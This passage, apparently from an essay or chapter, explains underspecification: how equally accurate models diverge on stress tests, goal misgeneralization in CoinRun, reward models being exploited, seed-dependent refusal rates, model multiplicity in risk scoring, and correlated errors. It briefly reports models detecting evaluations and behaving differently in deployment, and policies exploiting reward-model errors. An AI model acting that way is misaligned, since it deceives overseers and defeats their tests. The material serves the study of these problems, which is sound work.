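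Stress tests have an advantage over measures of disagreement because each test starts from a requirement. Nobody at the company would require robots to pass pillars on the left, so nobody would write a test for it, and the overseer would never see the 4,000 pillar cases. The weakness is that someone has to think of testing how the robots behave around people without vests.

To test whether a training procedure is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues run it repeatedly, usually changing only the seed, and confirm that the resulting models have nearly the same held-out score. They then give the models a stress test and check how widely the scores vary, whether the held-out score predicts them, and whether the differences are too consistent to be noise. If the held-out score closely predicted the stress-test scores, the models would not have been equally good. A drop shared by all the models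 would suggest a structural failure, while a spread in their scores points to underspecification.

In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Mean accuracy on held-out photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested the models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that contains copies of the held-out photographs damaged in various ways. On heavily pixelated copies, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the undamaged photographs did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones, and its accuracy on one kind of damage did little to predict its accuracy on another.

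The same team tested 30 copies of a larger classifier that was first trained on a much bigger photo collection. It was more accurate throughout, averaging 86.2% on held-out photographs and 46.2% on photographs with heavily altered contrast. Greater scale raised average accuracy, but the copies still differed, with standard deviations of 0.1 points on the held-out photographs and 1.9 points on the altered ones.

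In another case study, D'Amour and colleagues examined gender stereotypes in BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters. They first pretrained it on general text five times, using a different seed each time. They then trained each copy further for a specific task, a step called fine-tuning, with 20 different seeds. One task was to decide which noun a pronoun refers to, and all 100 resulting models had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%.

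The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either a person named by profession or someone else, and the wording made clear which. For each profession, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender shifted the model's answer, then correlated that shift with the percentage of women in the profession in American employment statistics. A model that ignored stereotypes would show no correlation. Across the 100 models, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier work had found between different types of model. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, they ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

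Accuracy and reliance on stereotypes were only weakly related on both tasks. Models could therefore do well without relying on stereotypes, which makes a structural failure unlikely. On the pronoun task, models that shared a pretraining seed tended to resemble one another, so some of the difference between models was present before fine-tuning.

Since these experiments in 2020, researchers have studied how differences between seeds develop during training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel compared language models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. They measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' next-word predictions. Early on, all the models mostly predicted common words and agreed closely. Between about the 256th and the 2,000th training step,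 they started to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, although their error continued to fall.

After that, the larger models slowly became more alike, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the models agreed less at the end of training than before it began. Error can therefore fall without agreement growing. The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest model in the comparison was tiny by present standards, and rare words are where an overseer would most want the trend to hold. The 8.57-point spread between speech models in 2026 is a further reason for caution.

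Stress tests can also mislead when a model distinguishes them from real use, a problem that hardly arose with image classifiers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in their international review of AI safety that models now do this more often. A stress test is evidence about deployment only if the model would behave the same way there, and a model that detects the test can meet the requirement during the evaluation and violate it afterwards.

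### An agent that runs past the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents whose only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

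The intention here was clear, because the reward was for the coin, and the agents scored badly by that reward. But agents trained from different seeds behaved alike. An overseer who trained several and compared them on levels with a misplaced coin would have found almost no disagreement by any measure.

The training levels didn't reward running right over reaching the coin, although consistent failure across seeds might suggest a structural failure. Both rules fit, since an agent that went for the coin would also have earned full reward on every training level. Something about the network or the training algorithm favoured the wrong rule every time. Adding even a few levels with randomly placed coins greatly improved the agents' behaviour.

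For this reason the definition has to cover all the models that a developer could have trained, including some that no seed happened to produce. The three situations look like this:

| Example | Does the intended rule fit the training data as well as the wrong one? | Do runs with different seeds behave differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes in BERT | Yes | Yes |
| CoinRun | Yes | No |
| Ink marks on skin | No | Not to be expected |

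An overseer therefore can't tell by comparing seeds whether a shared failure resembles CoinRun or the ink marks. The overseer has to ask whether a model that followed the intended rule would do any worse on the training data.

A third rule, going to the end wall, also fits the CoinRun levels. To test for it, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through that wall. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right.

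The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was at the wall, and across 950 images it did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So in a single training run, the actor and critic had learned different rules, and neither had learned to value the coin. An overseer who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

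Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal definition of goal misgeneralization. It has two parts:

test reward is low, and P(path | agent) > P(path | device)

The second part compares two explanations of the model's path. An "agent" pursues a goal, while a "device" follows fixed reactions without one. The researchers calculated the probability of each explanation in a small grid world. The probability of being an agent was 99.99% for a model that always reached the goal and for one that always went to the goal's old location. It was only 7% for a model that wandered when it started from a new place.

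The comparison separates competent behaviour from breakdown, but it gives the right goal and the wrong goal the same score. Only the reward, the first part of the definition, distinguishes them, and it comes from the person who set the task. The calculation also becomes impractical in large environments. Since 2022, researchers have begun to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue, but someone still has to say which goal was meant.

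### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The developer then trains the language model, known as the policy, to give answers that score higher.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with the same accuracy would give the same guidance. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The reward models' accuracy on held-out data was nearly equal, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

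The researchers then let each reward model choose the best of 16 answers to the same prompt. For summaries of online posts and for replies from a digital assistant, two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose the same answer only 39% to 45% of the time. Two that shared a pretraining seed agreed 55% to 70% of the time, while two models choosing at random would agree about 6% of the time.

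Choosing different answers isn't necessarily harmful, since several of the 16 may be equally good, like the two sides of a pillar. The scores are more informative. For summaries, the largest reward models gave a random answer 0.67 on average and gave their own highest-scoring answer out of 64 a score of 2.88. Reward models from other pretraining seeds gave those answers 2.35. That is still much higher than the score for a random answer, but about a quarter of the apparent improvement appeared only in the scores of the model that chose the answer.

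Stronger optimisation pressure did more damage. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains the policy to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, reducing that penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the policy's score from 1.43 to −0.35, as judged by a larger reward model. The policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model that trained it. This meets all four conditions for harmful underspecification, because training that was meant to improve the answers made them worse.

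Using a reward model also changes which inputs occur. Eisenstein et al., in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier version of the same work, observe that even choosing the best of several answers favours answers on which reward models are likely to disagree. An answer that one model overrates by mistake has a good chance of being chosen. In the warehouse, the ten people without vests just happened to be in the second building, whereas a policy in training moves towards separating inputs. A developer therefore can't assume that these inputs will stay rare because they were rare before training.

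All the reward models shared some failures. On the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, but after reinforcement learning the share rose to roughly half for three of the five reward models and for the five combined. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out the numbers. A list may be a good answer, so it is hard to tell whether the increase in lists is a failure without asking users. Leaving the numbers out of a news summary is more clearly a failure, and comparing the reward models would not have revealed it, because they all rewarded it.

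### When safety depends on the seed

Later experiments measured how seeds affect the behaviour of language models themselves. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets, neither of which contained safety-related questions. They used the same settings with five different seeds, then gave each model 440 requests it should refuse and measured the share it fulfilled.

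In the most extreme case, a model with about a billion parameters fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the model writes its answers, since the same model can refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. When the researchers switched that randomness off, the results still differed between seeds.

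The study supports the second and fourth conditions better than the others. Fraser and colleagues don't report how well the models performed the task they were fine-tuned for, so the first condition is an assumption. Whether the third condition holds depends on the request. Almost any developer wants a model to refuse help with terrorism, but the 440 requests also cover political persuasion and medical, legal and financial advice, where companies may have different settled policies or none. A single harmfulness score combines these requests with the ones about terrorism.

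In every comparison, fine-tuning made the models much more willing to fulfil the requests, although nothing in the data required it. This was the largest effect, and it didn't depend on the seed. A model fine-tuned on its own answers to the same questions was far less harmful than one fine-tuned on human answers, which suggests that the new content in the human answers was mainly responsible. As in CoinRun, a developer who looked only at the spread between seeds would have missed most of the problem.

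Disagreement can also come from pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained in separate runs on the same data, then given the same safety training, differ in which harmful requests they refuse.

### Two multiplication tables that share half their entries

In all these examples, the data failed to convey what someone intended. An experiment in pure mathematics involves no such intention but keeps everything else the same.

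A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few laws. The results of all the combinations form its multiplication table. The researchers took two groups that have the same 120 elements but different tables. Each element is a pair (h, k), where h is one of the 60 even rearrangements of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce) and k is 0 or 1. The two tables are

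first: (h₁, k₁) × (h₂, k₂) = (h₁h₂, k₁ + k₂)

second: (h₁, k₁) × (h₂, k₂) = (h₁φ(h₂), k₁ + k₂) if k₁ is 1, and the same as the first table if k₁ is 0

Here 1 + 1 = 0, and φ is a fixed one-to-one map from the rearrangements to themselves that preserves multiplication. The second table is the multiplication table for all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The two tables agree whenever k₁ is 0, which covers half the entries, and also wherever φ leaves h₂ unchanged. In total, they agree on 7,920 of 14,400 entries (55%) and differ on 6,480.

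The researchers trained 100 small networks on the shared entries, changing only the starting weights. About 6% completed the first table correctly and about 4% the second. The remaining 90% learned only the shared entries. These percentages are rough because so few networks completed a table.

The first condition holds, since both tables fit the training data perfectly. A held-out test doesn't distinguish the tables either, as networks trained on a random 60% of the shared entries always got the other 40% right. The second condition holds too, because networks that have learned different tables disagree on all 6,480 remaining entries.

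Whether any of this is a failure depends entirely on the third condition. If the teacher wanted the table for rearrangements of five objects, the 6% are wrong on 45% of all entries. If the teacher wanted the other table, the 4% are wrong on 45% of them. The networks and their answers are the same in both cases, so no one could tell which group had failed by examining them without knowing which table the teacher meant.

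A teacher's intention can also be partly settled. Suppose the teacher would accept either table, as long as it is complete and correct. Both successful groups of networks then satisfy the teacher, but the other 90% don't. Those networks' answers on the remaining entries varied widely and generally weren't a mixture of the two tables.

Simplicity might settle the matter if networks tend to learn the simpler of two rules, since people often mean the simpler one. The researchers tested part of this idea by training 10,000 networks on two smaller groups with 24 elements each. Of these networks, 6.5% learned the table for rearrangements of four objects, 0.5% learned its rival, and 93% learned neither.

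They compared the training error, the overall size of the weights, and the local learning coefficient at the end of training. The local learning coefficient roughly estimates how much freedom the weights have to change without raising the error, and a lower value indicates a simpler solution. Networks that had learned the more popular table tended to have lower values on all three measures. Those that had learned the rival table tended to have a higher error and a higher coefficient, though still lower than was typical for networks that had learned neither.

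The measures predicted only moderately well. Many networks that had learned neither table also had low values, perhaps because they had found some other simple rule that nobody recognised. The training error and the coefficient were so closely correlated that the experiment couldn't show which mattered.

The researchers also could not find a measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which table the networks would learn. With one pair of 96-element groups, the networks learned only the table in which the order of multiplication makes no difference, which looks like a preference for simplicity. With a pair of 100-element groups, they learned neither table, possibly because some answers were over-represented in the shared entries. Even a perfect measure would predict only which table a network learns, not whether the teacher wanted the more complicated one.

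Which table a network would learn was settled well before its answers on the remaining entries showed it. The researchers made small random changes to the weights at different points in training and then let training continue. Only early changes could alter which table a network learned.

Commitment didn't protect a network from later training, however. The researchers taught some networks the full table for rearrangements of five objects, using a random sample of all its entries, and then trained them further on the shared entries alone. About 7% of these networks partly lost the table they had learned, while still getting every shared entry right. A developer who continues to train a good model on ambiguous data could damage it in the same way without seeing its score change.

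The teacher's answer to any one of the 6,480 disputed entries is enough to tell a network that has learned one table from a network that has learned the other, while the answers to all 7,920 shared entries are not enough.

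## When disagreement is harmless

The warehouse company accepts either side of a pillar. A disagreement about which side to choose doesn't meet the four conditions for harmful underspecification, but that alone doesn't make it harmless.

Indifference is legitimate when every behaviour left open is equally acceptable to the principal and to those affected. Two other situations are easy to mistake for it. In the first, the outputs differ only in form, so there is no real choice to be indifferent about. In the second, the principal hasn't yet decided what they want, and whoever picks a model makes that decision without noticing.

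### Different words, same answer

Suppose a user asks a language model ten times for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" twice. A program that compares the exact wording counts three different answers, although all ten mean the same thing.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before they measure how much the answers vary. For two answers to the same question, a language model judges whether each implies the other. If both implications hold, the answers go into the same group. The researchers then calculate

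semantic entropy = − (the sum over all groups c of P(c) × ln P(c))

Here P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, or the group's share of the sampled answers if the model's probabilities aren't available. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. The formula gives 1.03 for the ten answers about France if each wording counts as its own group, and 0 if answers with the same meaning share a group. If the last two answers had named Lyon, semantic entropy would be 0.50.

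Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy, which measures how much answers vary in meaning, to detect wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it ranked a random correct answer as more reliable than a random wrong one 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for entropy over exact wordings. They sampled one model repeatedly in each test, but an overseer could also group answers from several equally good models by meaning.

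Whether two answers count as the same depends on what the user needs. A model asked when a television service launched sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the date. The researchers thought the difference probably didn't matter for that question, though it could matter to a lawyer checking a deadline. The amount of text that differs also doesn't show whether the meaning has changed. A model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib alternated between two names that differ only in their last letter, C or D, and only the one ending in C is correct.

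Longer texts can also differ in what they mention first. When the researchers had GPT-4 regenerate sentences in a biography, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next, without contradicting itself. So they broke each biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, generated new answers, and compared them.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number of points to each step an agent takes, and training looks for behaviour that earns the highest total. Points earned later count for less. Each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ between 0 and 1. Two reward functions can give different points to almost every step and still favour the same behaviour. The best-known way to produce such a pair is potential shaping:

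R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for states that end the task.

Suppose a robot makes a two-step delivery and earns 10 points on the second step, with γ equal to 0.9. The trip is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Let Φ be 4 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere. The first step then earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points and the second earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the trip is still worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9. The robot can't collect extra points by shuttling back and forth, because it loses 4 points when it turns back, or 3.6 after the discount. Shaping changes the total for every route from a given starting point by the same amount, so the best route doesn't change.

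Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a general test. Let f(R) be everything that a learner could observe, with unlimited data, if R were the true reward function. Let g(R) be what the developer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best behaviour. Not knowing which reward is the true one does no harm if, for every pair of reward functions,

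f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The data sort the reward functions into groups whose members the learner can't tell apart, and the intended use sorts them into groups whose members lead to the same result. The ambiguity is harmless if each group from the data fits inside a single group from the use. In the warehouse example, the first building's data put models A, B and C in one group, but the company's needs put only A and C together, so the ambiguity fails the test. It would pass if training could return only A and C.

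Many common kinds of data are enough if the developer only wants the best behaviour in the environment where the learning took place. Error-free comparisons between pairs of outcomes are an exception, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much. For example, if someone ranks a good parcel delivery above a late one and a late one above a lost one, we still don't know whether a guaranteed late delivery is better than a gamble with equal chances of a good delivery and a lost parcel. Comparisons with occasional mistakes can provide more information if people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, because the error rate then shows how close they are.

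Reward functions that are equivalent in one building may not be equivalent in another. Suppose the robot can push a parcel down a chute, and in the first building half the parcels land upright and half on their side. One reward function gives 10 points for upright and 0 for sideways, and another does the reverse, so both give the chute an average of 5 points. In a second building, where 90% land upright, the averages are 9 and 1. If carrying the parcel always earns 6 points, robots trained on either function would avoid the chute in the first building, but in the second, the robot trained on the first function would use it and the other would still avoid it.

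Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem has no limit when a reward can depend on the next state. If an action's chances of leading to different states change between two environments, then for any average value, some reward function matches the true one in the old environment and gives the action that value in the new one. A learner won't necessarily pick such a function, but an overseer who groups rewards, or models, by their behaviour in one setting has to check the grouping again in the next.

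### Indifferent or undecided

The pillars involve two distinct outcomes, and the company is happy with either. But a principal who expresses no preference when asked to choose may be undecided rather than indifferent. Suppose one robot reports a sleeping worker to the supervisor, while another drives on. The manager can see a case for safety and a case for privacy, and hasn't decided whether robots should watch the staff at all.

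In economics, a person is indifferent between two options if they judge each to be at least as good as the other. An undecided person has made neither judgement. Either person may pick one option today and the other tomorrow. If people could rank every pair of options, an observer could infer their preferences from their choices. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that this inference becomes harder once people may be unable to compare two options, because an undecided person who has to choose will still pick one.

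A small improvement to one option can separate the two cases, because if it does not settle the choice, the person was not indifferent. Suppose that passing pillars on the left saves the company one second per trip. The company would choose left, because it has no reason to prefer the right. Now suppose that the robot that reports sleeping workers costs one pound a month less to run. The manager would be glad to save the pound, but the saving would not settle whether the robot should watch the staff.

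The person could, however, have a firm preference for the other option that outweighs the improvement. Improving each option in turn rules this out:

| The person's attitude to X and Y | Choice between improved X and Y | Choice between X and improved Y |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Improved X | Improved Y |
| Clearly prefers X | Improved X | X |
| Undecided | Still unsettled | Still unsettled |

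The improvement must be noticeable and clearly for the better, but too small to outweigh a serious concern. An indifferent manager who overlooks the pound will seem undecided, and an undecided manager who is offered a million pounds may seem indifferent.

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) showed that an observer may be able to tell the two attitudes apart from choices alone. A standard rule of rational choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference, implies that if someone would accept either X or Y from one menu, then on any menu containing both, they'd accept X whenever they'd accept Y. The undecided manager breaks this rule. She would accept either "report" or "drive on" when those are the only options. When "report, with the pound" is added, she rejects plain "report" because a better version is available, but she could still accept "drive on". An indifferent manager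 would accept only the version with the pound. Eliaz and Ok built a theory of choice on a weaker rule, under which the undecided manager's pattern of choice doesn't count as irrational.

People show indifference when an experiment allows it. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them choose as many items from each as they liked. One randomly drawn menu then determined each person's reward. People who had chosen everything on that menu received a random item from it, while those who had chosen only some items could pick one, but lost money if they picked an item they had left out. Choosing everything was therefore safe only for people who didn't mind which item they got. The choices of 100 participants came close to a consistent ranking, and 83% of those rankings had at least one pair of tied items.

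Gerasimou also shows why forcing a single answer can mislead. Anna wants her community to plant trees, while Basel and Cora are equally happy with trees or a playground. If each has to name one project, Basel and Cora may both say "playground", which wins by two votes to one although nobody prefers it. If they can name both, trees win. In the same way, a labeller who has to write "left" or "right" at every pillar produces data that seem to show a preference.

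An experimenter can also let people put off the choice. An indifferent person gains nothing by waiting, but an undecided one may want time to think or ask for advice. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), participants who could defer sometimes did. A model in which people defer unless they have a clear favourite better explained the behaviour of most participants who didn't fully fit the standard theory.

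At the pillars, an overseer can accept whichever behavior the random seed produces. Doing the same for sleeping workers would give the company a surveillance policy that nobody chose. That case doesn't meet the four conditions for harm, because nobody has decided what the model should do, but it should still go to the manager.

### From the principal's indifference to harmlessness

Suppose the overseer has confirmed that the company really is indifferent about the pillars. The argument for ignoring the disagreement then runs as follows:

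1. Models A and C differ only in the side on which they pass a pillar.
2. The company is indifferent between the two sides.
3. If the principal is indifferent between two behaviours, it doesn't matter which of them a model shows.
4. So the disagreement between A and C is harmless.

One objection to premise 1 is that the difference at the pillars could be a sign of a deeper one. Perhaps C passes on the right because it follows a painted line, and in another building the line leads off a loading dock. The choice at the pillars would still be harmless, and the danger would be at the dock, but this defends the conclusion only for the inputs that someone has examined.

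Premise 2 can fail through ignorance. A company that hasn't heard about a stairwell to the right of one pillar may sincerely say that it doesn't mind. The overseer therefore needs to know whether the company would still be indifferent if it knew what each behaviour leads to.

Premise 3 is the weakest. A principal may not mind something that matters a great deal to other people, may be indifferent about each choice but not about many choices together, and may have considered only an ordinary range of behaviour. A defender could repair the premise by requiring that the principal has considered all of this. That would make premise 3 hard to deny, but it would also make premise 2 much harder to establish, and asking the company which side it prefers would no longer be enough.

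### The people who live with the choice

Prisons in Catalonia have used a scoring system called RisCanvi since 2009 to help staff judge how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, trained possible replacements on the records of released prisoners. They kept 78 models with nearly the same error in training and similarly small gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The models weighted the 43 facts about each prisoner quite differently.

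The researchers tested the 78 models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of the people got the same prediction from all 78. If each model were wrong about 35% of the people and the errors were spread as evenly as possible, two models would agree only about 54% of the time. But the models mostly made the same mistakes, and the disagreements tended to involve people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

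That still leaves roughly 560 people whose prediction depended on the choice of model. The choice would matter to a prisoner hoping for parole, even though a prison service that cared only about accuracy and equal treatment of groups would be indifferent between the 78 models. The count of 560 is a lower bound, like any count from a sample of models.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with models trained without searching for smaller gaps between groups, this rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%, while the current system misses 84.3%. Among the people tested, the rule wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed about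 75 more reoffenders than those models did.

The rule can still harm victims of new crimes. Its good accuracy may also be partly due to this dataset. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended, because confirming that someone had not reoffended took five years, and that period hadn't ended by the start of the test year. This likely biased the models toward predicting reoffending too often, and taking the lowest score counteracted that bias.

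Scholars disagree about whether an arbitrary choice of model wrongs the people it disadvantages. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, argue that a choice that seems unimportant on average can have severe consequences for one person. A job applicant whose result changes from model to model can't tell which applications deserve more effort, and advice on how to improve may be useless after the next update. The choice can also affect people who never applied, since more can be learned from some models than from others about the individuals in their training data. They also argue that the choice can count as discrimination under Canadian law when it burdens a protected group more heavily.

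Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision in ordinary hiring or lending wrongs no one. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", they conclude that the complaint makes most sense as a claim that the employer's method serves the employer's own aims badly. But an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race is wrong for a different reason, and can be wrong even when it serves the employer's aims. They also make exceptions for promises, for criteria on which applicants have relied, and for criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty to be accurate. Their argument therefore doesn't justify a prison service in treating the 78 models as interchangeable.

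They argue that the wrong is exclusion at scale. If many employers use one algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, the same person may be turned down everywhere. Excluding someone from a whole area of life requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule does not provide one. Even a rule that serves the employers well may not be enough to justify it. In practice, decisions are often not isolated, since more than a third of the hundred largest American companies use the same screening firm, HireVue.

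Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them qualified. One model picks nine of the ten and misses Juan, and an equally accurate model misses Alice instead. If ten employers all use the first model, all ten reject Juan. Creel and Hellman recommend choosing a model at random for each decision. If each employer does this independently with these two models, the chance that all ten reject Juan falls to 1 in 1,024, with no loss of accuracy.

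This remedy helps only people the models disagree about. The Catalan models mostly erred on the same people, and choosing a model at random would not help a prisoner whom all 78 misjudged. The lowest-score rule has the same limit. It is also harder to apply to hiring, where accepting every candidate that any model accepts could mean accepting more people than there are jobs.

### A mixed fleet

The company can also stop being indifferent about the pillars even if the people affected stay the same. Suppose it runs robots with models A and C in the same warehouse, and two robots approach a pillar from opposite directions, each passing it on its own left or its own right.

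| Robots | Where they pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | On opposite sides of the pillar | Both get through |
| C and C | On opposite sides of the pillar | Both get through |
| A and C | On the same side of the pillar | They meet head-on |

If a fraction q of a large fleet runs model C and the rest run model A, two randomly chosen robots run different models with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 18% when a tenth of the robots run C and 50% when half of them do. The company can be indifferent between a fleet of A and a fleet of C and still strongly prefer not to mix them, just as a country can choose either side of the road for driving but needs everyone to use the same one.

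No test of a single robot would reveal the problem, because A and C each pass every pillar safely. The overseer has to ask about combinations as well as single choices. Combining the models inside one robot can be worse, because a robot that averaged the steering commands of A and C would drive straight into the pillar.

Switching models later can have a similar effect. Workers who have learned that robots pass on the left will step to the right, so replacing every A with C overnight would put the workers in the robots' way. The company would then have a reason to keep the robots passing on the left, though it had none when it bought them.

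### Quantities that nobody specified

When people say they are indifferent to something, they usually have an ordinary range in mind. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), who warns that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those other variables.

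Suppose the company rewards its robots only for speed, and passing a pillar takes 10 + 0.02c seconds, where c is the gap between robot and pillar in centimetres. A gap of 60 centimetres takes 11.2 seconds and a gap of 80 takes 11.6. The company wouldn't mind which of these the robot used. But each centimetre closer saves a little time, so stronger optimisation keeps narrowing the gap until the robot passes one centimetre from the pillar at full speed and any wheel slip causes a crash. If the gap had no effect on time, the reward would not push it towards either extreme. The danger comes from variables that the objective leaves out but that can still raise the score slightly.

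Soares recounts an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects designs, to develop an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby machines, instead of oscillating on its own. The people who set the task had not thought of those machines as part of the problem.

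He gives a more extreme example, a since-withdrawn proposal to build a system that maximises signs of human happiness. Nobody describing a happy person thinks to specify a size, because almost everyone is roughly two metres tall. But a system that tries to produce as many smiling figures as possible does best by making them tiny, and the smallest things that can imitate a smile have little or no moral worth.

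The difference between a robot that leaves a gap of 60 centimetres and one that leaves 80 is harmless today, but the overseer still has a reason to record that the company never specified the gap. The easiest safeguard is to ask the company how narrow a gap it would accept, and to enforce that limit before further training.

### When informed people disagree

On some questions, well-informed people disagree and no answer is right for all of them. One model may remove a crude joke from an online forum while another leaves it up, and sensible moderators may support either decision. Most of the moderators have settled views that conflict, so they aren't indifferent, though it can look that way because neither model is clearly wrong.

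Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe how developers often hide such conflicts by taking a majority vote. If six of ten people label the joke hateful, the training data will record it as hateful and omit the disagreement. This can harm particular groups. Models have wrongly labelled posts in African American English as toxic and have failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

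The minority may also know something that the majority doesn't. Experts on hate speech often label posts differently from people recruited online, and people who share the background of a post's author may recognise a meaning that others miss. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can improve judgement even on complex questions that have a right answer. An overseer who treats every contested case as a matter of taste will therefore discard evidence of error.

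The forum's owner could decide whose judgement counts, or adopt a written rule that permits several answers. Until then, the forum has no settled position on the joke, even if every moderator has made up their mind. Keeping the six-to-four vote with the label would let the overseer find such cases later and see which moderators to ask for their reasons.

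## Is disagreement evidence of error?

The forum's moderators can split six to four over a joke without any of them making a mistake. But if two models give different founding years for the same company, at least one is wrong, because the question has only one right answer. An overseer who treats every disagreement as a sign of error assumes that every input has only one right answer, which is false at the warehouse's 4,000 free-standing pillars.

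When each question has one right answer, disagreement between two models puts a lower limit on their error. At least one model is wrong each time they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. For example, two diagnostic models that disagree on 30% of scans must be wrong on at least 15% of scans on average. The overseer can work this out without knowing any of the right answers. There is no matching upper limit, because both models could make the same mistake on the scans where they agree.

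### What a vote shows

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often an ideal panel would disagree. They assumed that each question has two possible answers, every adviser has the same chance of being right, and the advisers err independently. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions. Yet at least two advisers disagree with the majority on about 61% of questions, so a panel can disagree often even when its majority is almost always right.

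A narrow vote is still a reason for doubt. If p is each adviser's chance of being right, and the winning answer leads by m votes, then

chance that the winning answer is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

If two answers are equally likely at the start and 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall. It is right only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6, but more than 99.999% of the time when the vote is unanimous.

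That last figure holds only if the advisers err independently. If all 14 had learned the same rule and always erred together, every vote would be unanimous and the answer would be right only 70% of the time. An overseer can't tell from the votes alone whether unanimous advisers reached their answer independently or by the same rule.

### Errors that models share

Language models often make the same mistakes. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

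Models can share errors without being obviously related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions in one test, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so an overseer can't count on better models to make more independent errors.

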